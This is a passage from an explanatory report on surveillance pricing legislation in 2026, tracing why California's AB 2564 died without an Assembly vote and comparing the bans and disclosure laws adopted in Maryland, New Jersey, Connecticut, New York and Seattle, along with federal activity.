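The Senate passed the bill 22 to 14, with four senators not voting. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each house, so Republicans could not block the bill alone, and Ward's difficulty was with members of his own party.

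### Back in the Assembly

The bill returned to the Assembly the same day. It needed 41 votes there and had won 42 in May, so without new supporters, Ward could lose only one vote. The bill had also changed a great deal since May. It now had no penalties of its own and left more room for discounts, which might have appealed to some members who had not voted in May, but some earlier supporters might have thought it too weak to be worth passing.

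Turnout made the count harder to predict. CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August session, shows that bills with no opposition got between 57 and 66 of 80 possible votes that morning. Members were missing from every vote, and a supporter's absence hurts a bill as much as a vote against it.

An author who is short of votes can "move the call", which keeps the vote open while the author looks for more. Ward did this that morning with AB 2222, a bill on tax credits for local news that needed 54 votes, and it eventually passed. His AB 1813, on renewable electricity, passed with 41 votes, the minimum needed. So did AB 1609, which gives people a right to reach a human in customer service, after its author had softened it to meet business objections. Ward was therefore present for at least part of the day and able to win close votes.

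The Assembly never held a final vote on AB 2564, so no roll call shows who would have supported it. That is why LegiScan put the bill at "50% progression" even though it had passed both houses.

In an early story for the radio station KALW, Fenzi mistakenly reported that lawmakers had passed the ban and that Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. Newsom never had to take a position. The same story quoted Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that most companies use some form of surveillance pricing. Nobody has published evidence to support so broad a claim.

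### Why was there no vote?

The simplest explanation is that time ran out. The bill did miss the midnight deadline for a concurrence vote, as Novak wrote, but that doesn't explain why the Assembly didn't vote before then. Excluding budget bills, the Assembly's daily summary shows 30 bills that passed the Senate on 31 August and needed concurrence. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes to 28 of them, and for 11 of those it first suspended one of its own rules.

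The two bills the Assembly left without a vote were AB 2564 and AB 1560, which concerns certifying lobbyists. The table compares them with two bills that passed the Senate by narrow margins and one that the Assembly rejected.

| Bill | Subject | Senate vote | Assembly's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2564 | Surveillance pricing | 22–14 | No vote |
| AB 1560 | Lobbyist certification | 39–0 | No vote |
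| AB 1156 | Fees for ending farmland contracts to build solar plants | 21–14 | Accepted the changes |
| AB 2575 | AI in health care | 21–10 | Accepted the changes |
| AB 1128 | Rent caps in mobile-home parks | 25–10 | Refused the changes |

The Assembly had time for some controversial bills that arrived on the last day. But the summary doesn't say what time each bill arrived, so AB 2564 may have come later than the others. A contested bill also takes longer than one with 60 safe votes, which can pass in a minute or two, because members want to debate it and its author may need to hold the vote open.

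A second possibility is that Ward didn't have the votes. This is easy to believe given his thin margin in May, and an author who expects to lose has little reason to ask for a roll call that puts the defeat on record. Authors do sometimes take that risk, though, as happened with AB 1128. A failed vote at midnight wouldn't have hurt Ward's bill, which would have died anyway, but his colleagues might have resented having to vote on it two months before an election.

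Consumer Watchdog blamed the Assembly, saying it "declined to take up" the vote after accepting the industry's warnings about small businesses. The group did not say who it believed had made that choice. Three people with influence over the Assembly floor had voted for the bill in the May roll call: Speaker Robert Rivas, Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry and Josh Lowenthal, who was presiding on the morning of 31 August. They may have changed their minds, or still supported the bill but decided not to spend the last hours on it. AB 1560 also failed to get a vote, though no senator had opposed it.

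The public record does not show which of these explanations is right, but a combination is most likely. The bill arrived on the last day with hardly any votes to spare, so taking it up would have used scarce time on a vote that Ward might lose. If the Senate had acted a few days earlier, he could have kept looking for votes. The vote on AB 605 also had to be held open on 31 August, but that bill had arrived three days earlier, and it passed.

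The Assembly met again on 1 September, but it could not have passed the ban then. After the deadline, California lawmakers can pass only a few kinds of bill, such as budget bills and urgent ones that take effect immediately. In CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2026) transcript for that day, members take up the budget and an urgent bill creating a Dolly Parton Day. AB 2564 was not an urgent bill, and making it one would have raised the votes it needed from 41 to 54.

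At least one other privacy bill ended the same way. SB 1013, which would have regulated license-plate cameras, "did not get the chance to be voted on before the deadline passed", its author said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*. The Legislature did pass other bills regulating new technology that session. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills on automated firing decisions, AI in clinics, synthetic performers in advertising and chatbots for children. Few of these affected how shops set their prices, which may be why retailers resisted them less.

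### How each side responded

Kloczko called the warnings about lost discounts "simply inaccurate" and listed the offers that the final text allowed. The list was right, but dismissing the warnings went too far, because the bill would have barred stores from using a customer's whole profile to choose a discount.

Kloczko's more original point was that the data can be wrong. After asking large data brokers for their files, Kloczko received hundreds of pages of guesses, on subjects from net worth to favorite brands. Experian had a score for "impulse shoppers", on which Kloczko rated below average. One broker got Kloczko's race, income and brand preferences wrong. A store that relied on such a file could charge someone extra for wealth they don't have or undercharge them by mistake, and the shopper would have no way to know which had happened.

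The California Retailers Association welcomed the failure of the bill, which it called "overly broad". But its president, Rachel Michelin, told Novak she hoped lawmakers would begin the next year with the points everyone agreed on.

In that offer, retailers and CalChamber were willing to accept limits only on price increases, an approach Ward's side had already rejected as too easy to get around. Both sides say they oppose using people's data to overcharge them, but they disagree about whether withholding a coupon counts as overcharging.

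Ward does not appear to have publicly explained the missing Assembly vote. Before the Senate voted, he told Chabria he wanted a marketplace in which "everybody is being treated the same".

### Where things stood in early December

As of 5 December, two days before the new session opens, no one appears to have announced a successor to AB 2564. A new author could reuse Ward's text, but it would have to go through committees and floor votes in both houses again.

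The 42 votes Ward won in May might be a poor guide to the bill's support in the new Assembly, because all 80 seats were up for election in November. Some members had already decided to leave or had reached their term limits. Jacqui Irwin, who backed AB 2564 in committee but did not vote on it in May, told colleagues on 31 August that she was presenting her last bill.

Even a ban introduced on the opening day of the next session would go to a new governor, because Newsom's term ends in early January and legislators normally have to wait 30 days after a bill is introduced before they can act on it.

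## Bans and disclosure rules adopted elsewhere in 2026

While AB 2564 was failing in California, three other states banned some forms of surveillance pricing. Maryland and New Jersey limited their bans to groceries and similar goods, while Connecticut's covers almost every retailer. In July, the law firm Skadden (2026) counted more than 50 pending bills on the subject in 26 states. Seattle enacted a ban in October, and New York City's council passed one in November. A milder New York State rule, adopted in 2025, lets companies personalize prices if they tell the shopper.

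| Law | Date | Goods or services | Data | Discounts | Who enforces it | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State notice law | 2025 | Both | Personal data used by an algorithm | Most need a notice too | Attorney General | Up to $1,000 per violation | November 2025 |
| Maryland ban | Signed 28 April 2026 | Untaxed food from large grocers and delivery services | Personal data | Allowed, even if personalized | Attorney General | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeat | 1 October 2026 |
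| Connecticut ban and notice law | Signed 27 May 2026, revised in June | Both; ban for retailers and food delivery, notice for others | Personal data collected with technology | Allowed for listed purposes | Attorney General | Those for unfair trade practices | 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey ban | Signed 23 July 2026 | Groceries and household goods | Personal data | Allowed for broad groups and loyalty programs with published terms | Attorney General and shoppers | Damages, tripled if willful, and consumer-fraud penalties | 1 August 2027 |
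| New York City ban | Council vote 12 November 2026 | Both | Personal data used by an algorithm | Allowed if "legitimate and transparent" | City consumer department | Up to $1,000 per violation | Awaiting the mayor in mid-November |
| AB 2564 | Senate vote 31 August 2026 | Goods | Personal information, plus random variation online | Allowed on equal terms for listed reasons | Mainly public prosecutors | Up to $2,500 under another law | Never |

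### Maryland's ban on higher grocery prices

Maryland was the first state to restrict surveillance pricing directly instead of only requiring disclosure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026). The law calls the practice "dynamic pricing", which usually means changing a price for everybody. An earlier draft would have restricted such changes within the same business day. As enacted, the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) covers personalized prices, whether the seller collected the shopper's data or bought it.

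The ban applies to stores of at least 15,000 square feet that sell food exempt from sales tax, and to services that deliver such food. These sellers may not use personal data to set a higher price for that food. A supermarket could still use personal data to charge a customer more for a thermometer, because the ban covers only food.

The act doesn't specify what the price has to be higher than. If a grocer lists eggs at $4.79 and sends a 50-cent coupon to everyone except its most loyal customers, those customers pay more because of their data. But they pay the list price, so the grocer can argue that it has not set a higher price for anyone.

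The grocer probably wouldn't need that argument, because the act also has nine exemptions. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists them, and several are very broad:

- Promotional offers, loyalty benefits and other temporary discounts or price changes meant to keep existing customers.
- Any price that a store offers through a loyalty program that anyone can join.
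- Any price that comes with a subscription.
- Any price for a shopper who agrees to provide personal data in order to get it.

The last three exemptions cover "a price" rather than only a discount. Read literally, they would let a delivery app use its members' data to charge some of them more than others, and even more than the public price. The consent exemption nearly undoes the ban online, where a store can ask for permission before it shows any price. But the act uses the definition of consent from Maryland's privacy law, so a line in the terms of use may not count as consent.

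Novak reports that activists called the law basically toothless. That is a fair description of what a determined grocer could get away with, but the act would still stop a store from raising the price of milk for a shopper who isn't in its loyalty program and hasn't agreed to anything. Most people think of that practice when they hear the term "surveillance pricing".

Some of Maryland's exemptions are sensible. The law lets a chain charge different prices in different places because of local supply and demand, which settles a question AB 2564 left to the courts. It also exempts corrections of pricing errors and price resets after a computer outage.

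Maryland lawmakers removed a protection for loyalty programs and group discounts that required stores to list who qualified for a discount. They gave loyalty programs a broader exemption without that condition, which left grocers better off. ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), an update from a shopping-center trade group, suggests instead that lawmakers removed protection for both loyalty programs and group discounts.

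The legality of group discounts is less clear. A separate clause bars these sellers from using data about a legally protected trait to deny a shopper an advantage that others get, and the nine exemptions don't apply to it. Age is a protected trait in many settings, so a lawyer could argue that a discount for customers over 65 is illegal. A court would probably resist that reading, but the deleted text would have explicitly protected senior discounts.

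Only the Attorney General can enforce the ban, and the office must send the company a notice of violation and wait 45 days before bringing a case. If the company fixes the problem in that time, the Attorney General can't sue. A grocer could therefore overcharge people for a year, stop when the notice arrives and pay no penalty. The act doesn't define what counts as a fix or require refunds.

The Attorney General's office expected to need one more lawyer and one technologist, at about $325,000 a year. The state's budget analysts doubted this and assumed a minimal cost until complaints came in. But complaints may be a poor guide to the workload, since shoppers can't see each other's prices.

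### New Jersey lets shoppers sue

On 23 July, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the Fair Price Protection Act, which makes surveillance pricing a violation of the state's Consumer Fraud Act. Senator Joe Lagana, one of the sponsors, called the practice "a modern form of consumer fraud" in the state's announcement.

New Jersey's law is much narrower than the original proposal, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026), but it still covers more than Maryland's. Its definition of groceries excludes restaurant food but includes paper products, cleaning supplies, pet food, and health and beauty products, which might include a thermometer. The ban covers stores of any size and applies to any price that varies with personal data, including a lower one, unless an exemption applies.

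The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) makes an inflated list price harder to use than Maryland's does. A price counts as a discount only if it is below one that the store advertised or offered to the public in its "recent, regular course of business" and did not set just to make a reduction possible. This is more specific than AB 2564's "bona fide market price", but a store could still meet it by charging a high price for a while and selling a few items at it.

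Stores can give discounts to broad groups such as teachers if they publish the terms. They can also run opt-in loyalty programs, including ones that offer members individual coupons based on their purchases.

Until 28 June, the bill's loyalty rule required all members to receive "uniform pricing benefits". An Assembly committee then changed this to pricing benefits offered under uniform terms and conditions. Under the earlier wording, a grocer could hardly have sent one member a coupon for coffee and another one for tea. Under the final wording, it can probably do so if the same published rule applies to both. A grocer might claim that "our software picks offers for you from your purchases" is a uniform term. Whether that claim succeeds could depend on the state's Division of Consumer Affairs, which may write detailed rules.

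Business groups still warned that the law could endanger loyalty programs and discounts, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning ‘surveillance pricing’ on groceries* (2026). The law's text doesn't support that warning for coupons based on past purchases. However, the exemption requires a store to disclose its discounts and data practices to members, publish the program's terms, and give the disclosures to the state within 14 days of a request. The store also can't reuse the data behind a permitted price difference for anything else unless the shopper consents.

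New Jersey's law protects chains with local prices less than Maryland's does, because it has no exemption for local supply and demand. It does allow price differences that reflect reasonable costs, as long as the price doesn't change more than once in 24 hours. A committee deleted a phrase that would have excluded data used to assess "local marketplace conditions" from the definition of location. A chain whose app uses a shopper's ZIP code to find the right price list may have to wait for a regulation or a court ruling to know whether that is legal.

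New Jersey's ban differs from the other states' mainly in who can enforce it. Skadden describes it as the first surveillance pricing law under which consumers can sue, including in a class action, where one case covers many people. They can recover what they lost, or three times that if the company acted willfully. One shopper who overpaid by $1 for eggs would have little reason to sue. But if a chain overcharged by $1 on 50,000 sales, a class could claim $50,000, or $150,000 if the chain acted willfully, which is enough to interest a lawyer.

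A class action also lets shoppers demand a company's pricing records, if they know enough to start the case. Loss is still hard to prove when a store gives coupons only to some shoppers.

Skadden's summary also lists a $50,000 minimum recovery per violation for the Attorney General and a ban on connecting electronic shelf labels to surveillance pricing, but Assembly committees deleted both in the last week of June, before the two houses passed the bill. The general ban covers a personalized price wherever it appears, so deleting the label provision changes little. The loss of the minimum recovery matters more, because it would have let the Attorney General collect a large sum even when each shopper lost only a few cents.

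The act's remaining provision is a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, scheduled to begin on 1 February 2027. Stores can still repair or replace labels they already have. Meanwhile, the state's Innovation Authority must study whether such labels affect surveillance pricing.

### Connecticut bans it for shops and requires a notice from everyone else

Connecticut passed three versions of its pricing rules in one session. The first was in SB 4, a large privacy bill that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, a second bill replaced SB 4's section on pricing, and a third, HB 5563, then replaced that version. The final rules are in the third bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026).

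Under the version Lamont signed in May, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026), a business could offer a personal discount to keep a customer only if it was selling a service. HB 5563 extended this exemption to goods and added discounts meant to attract new customers, win back lapsed ones or sell an additional item. Lawmakers also widened the ban to include digital goods and prices aimed at a group as well as at one person, and they delayed the start date from October 2026 to July 2027.

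The ban prohibits retailers and services that deliver for food sellers from using personal data collected through technology to set a customized price for a good or service. Because the ban covers fees for services, a grocery delivery app can't charge everyone $4 for eggs and then use such data to personalize the delivery fee, which AB 2564 might have allowed. The app can still charge more for a longer trip.

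In Connecticut, hotels, tutoring companies and other sellers that aren't retailers may personalize their prices, but they have to disclose it online. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law* gives the required wording: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Sellers don't need the notice for a discount or for the genuine market price. Only prices above the market price require it, so the word "increased" should be accurate whenever the notice appears.

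It also leaves an easy way around the notice. A hotel could raise its public rate to $300 and use personal data to give most visitors $50 off. If the hotel can show that $300 is a genuine market price, it would not have to give anyone the notice, because visitors either pay that price or get a discount.

In Consumer Reports' *statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law*, policy analyst Grace Gedye said businesses may think they can raise list prices under the law and then give certain shoppers discounts based on their willingness to pay. She still considered the law an improvement on Maryland's.

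The size of this gap depends on what shops have to publish. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the law as exempting a discount only if the seller prominently posts it and its terms. On that reading, a secret coupon for everyone but the father would be illegal. But Consumer Reports asked the legislature to make public disclosure a condition of the discount exemptions, which suggests it doesn't think the law already clearly requires this. The Attorney General may have to settle the question, since shoppers can't sue.

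Connecticut protects discounts more than AB 2564 does. It allows discounts for lapsed customers, so the pet store from the California debate could probably send its $4 coupon there if it posted the terms.

### New York State's unsigned bill

New York's Legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June. The bill would ban prices based on a consumer's personal data but exempt loyalty and membership programs. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, had urged lawmakers to pass the bill, which shares its name with Senator Gallego's bill in Congress. Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, reported that legislators did not ban digital price tags.

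New York's bill also has a disclosure rule for automated pricing that uses no personal data. A company would have to say that it uses such a system and name the kinds of information that affect the price. It could then run random price tests like Instacart's. This approach falls between AB 2564, which would have banned such tests, and the bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, which wouldn't cover a truly random test because they apply only to pricing that uses personal data.

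Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 November (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*), and no later decision has come to light. ICSC wrote in July that she would have 30 days to act, but in New York that period begins only when the Legislature formally delivers a bill to the governor, which can be months after the vote. Supporters worry that even if Hochul signs, she could weaken the wording. New York governors often agree to sign a bill on the condition that the Legislature amends it afterward.

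Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed HB 1210, which would have restricted both individualized prices and individualized wages, on 2 June. He wrote that the bill would capture "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and that many Coloradans would lose discounts. Business groups in California made a similar argument. In a June comparison, Crowell & Moring had counted Colorado among four states with a surveillance pricing law, but the veto makes that count out of date.

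### Seattle, New York City and San Francisco

Seattle became the first US city to ban surveillance pricing when its measure became law in October.

New York City's council followed on 12 November, voting 44 to 5 for a bill that covers services as well as goods, so unlike AB 2564 it would apply to rides and hotel rooms. The bill bans using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing, according to *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, a post by EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the bill.

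The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation, compared with Maryland's maximum of $10,000. The smaller fine may still be enough to deter overcharging. If a store makes an extra $10 each time it overcharges someone, and each sale is a separate violation, a $1,000 fine makes the practice unprofitable once the city catches more than one case in 100. An agency's ability to catch that many depends on its access to company records.

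The council cited a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company, who alleged that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low because they might have no other way home. If true, this would be the clearest case yet of a seller using data about a person's need to set their price. But it is one person's account, and the council named no supporting documents. Smalley, who reported the allegation, also wrote that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited.

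Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. He said that when companies use personal data to decide what people pay, "you only stand to lose", which is an overstatement because some people pay less. The bill was awaiting his decision on 17 November, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). No report that he signed it has been found, but the bill may not need his signature. A New York City bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it, and 44 votes are more than enough to override a veto.

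Gedye, who worked on the bill for Consumer Reports, expects it to affect pricing outside the city, since companies that have to change their pricing for eight million New Yorkers may do the same for everyone. This is plausible for a company with one national website. But software that can charge two neighbors different prices can also treat New Yorkers differently, so companies that profit from personalized pricing may keep it where it is legal.

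San Francisco was debating its own proposal in July. Guariglia and Tsukayama (2026), in *San Francisco*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation post, urged the city not to accept the industry's defense of surveillance pricing. They see the practice as part of a larger business model in which companies collect as much personal data as they can and then look for ways to profit from it. San Francisco had not passed a ban by mid-November, when New York became the second city, after Seattle, to pass one. A ban in San Francisco would partly substitute for AB 2564 for a small share of Californians.

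### New York's notice law and the free-speech case

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A company that uses an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set a price must display this message beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The law covers discounts as well as increases. It exempts some subscription offers, insurers and banks, and ride fares that use location only to calculate the trip. The Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation.

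The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to stop the law in July 2025. It argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing stores to speak against their own interests. It also argued that the message would mislead shoppers by making an ordinary loyalty discount sound sinister.

US courts are skeptical when a government tells people what to say, but they are less strict about commercial information. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan applied this test and dismissed the retailers' case in October 2025.

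The result seems right, at least on whether the message is factual, since a store has to post it only when an algorithm used personal data to set the price. The retailers argue more persuasively that the message can mislead shoppers even though it is true. Someone who sees the notice beside a $20 thermometer may assume that the store is overcharging them, when the notice appears because they got $10 off.

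Connecticut's wording avoids this by applying only to increases. It could still attract a lawsuit, because a company might dispute that its price was above the market price, and the notice would then no longer state an uncontroversial fact. A ban is less open to this kind of challenge because it restricts what a seller charges without requiring the seller to say anything.

### Whether to ban the price or disclose it

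Suppose the father shopping late at night sees New York's notice next to a $30 thermometer. He learns that the store used his data to set the price, but not which data it used or whether other people are paying $20. If no other store can deliver by morning, he pays $30 anyway, whereas a ban would have protected him.

A notice can deter personalized pricing if enough shoppers react to it. In the invented figures from the start of this account, the store's expected profit is $14 if it shows the father a price of $30 and $9 if it shows him the ordinary price of $20. If the notice drives away half of the people who would have paid $30, the expected profit at that price falls to $7, and the store does better by charging everyone $20. The lower price becomes more profitable once the notice drives away more than about 36% of those buyers. Fewer will leave if they are in a hurry, or if they have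 stopped reading the notice because every site they visit carries it.

Selective coupons cause problems for both bans and disclosure rules. If the store lists the thermometer at $30 and software sends a $10 coupon to everyone but the father, the shoppers with coupons should see a notice, because an algorithm used their data to set their price. But the father, whom the notice was meant to warn, sees the public price, so the store can argue that it doesn't need to show him one.

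On the other hand, a disclosure rule still allows useful discounts. A grocer can keep sending pasta-sauce coupons to the customers most likely to try a new brand, and lawmakers don't have to write a long list of exemptions that lawyers will dispute. A disclosure rule is also easier to apply to the whole economy, which is presumably why Connecticut used one for the businesses it didn't want to subject to a ban.

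Disclosure notices also help researchers measure how common personalized pricing is. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told Marketplace that the practice isn't very widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common, and that shoppers would find it very hard to detect. In a state with a notice law, researchers could visit a few hundred websites and count the prices that carry the notice. The count would miss companies that break the law, but it would still be better than the guesses both sides have relied on. Researchers couldn't do this under a ban, because companies that comply would have no personalized prices and the others would hide them.

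Notices could also weaken Attorney General Bonta's case against unexpected uses of data, because companies could say that shoppers now expect personal prices.

A notice law is about as hard to enforce as a ban, because proving a violation of either requires access to the pricing system. The two rules can also work together, as in the New York State bill.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

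The US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on surveillance pricing in the summer of 2026, and members of both parties were worried about it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "one of the biggest scams in American history", Novak reported. Hawley was especially concerned that companies could use AI to find the highest price each person would pay. Despite the bipartisan concern, Congress has not passed a ban.

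Congress has not passed a law that would override the new state bans. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal under which Congress would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. If Congress overrode only AI laws, much of this legislation might remain in force, because Maryland's and Connecticut's bans depend on the use of personal data and would apply even to a very simple program.

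The federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a more definite limit, because it bars states and cities from regulating airline fares. Airlines would probably rely on it if New York City tried to fine them over personalized ticket prices, and they might also use it against Connecticut's notice. So Congress or a federal agency would probably have to act to regulate surveillance pricing in air travel, where people often suspect it.

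In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft policy statement on what it calls "personalized pricing". Such a statement explains how the commission intends to apply the laws it already enforces, including a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can use it to warn companies that hiding the use of personal data may be deceptive, but not to create a new ban like Connecticut's. No final version appears to have been published, and the commission was still gathering facts in October, when it ordered nine companies to explain their pricing.

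Christopher Mufarrige, a nominee to the commission, told senators on 1 December that he expected more activity on price transparency in the coming year, according to Crowell & Moring. A focus on transparency would be closer to New York's notice law than to the bans. If the commission takes that approach, states will remain the main source of rules on whether companies may personalize prices.

### Early enforcement

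Maryland's is the only state ban already in force, and no penalty under it is publicly known. That is unsurprising, because the law took effect on 1 October and gives a grocer 45 days to fix a problem after the Attorney General sends a notice. Even a grocer notified on the first day would have had until 15 November. If it changed its prices in that time, it would face no case, and the public might never hear about it.

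The silence may therefore mean that Maryland's grocers never personalized food prices, that they have stopped, or that they are relying on the exemptions for loyalty programs and consent. The results should be easier to interpret after New Jersey's law takes effect in August 2027, because shoppers there will be able to sue without waiting for the Attorney General.
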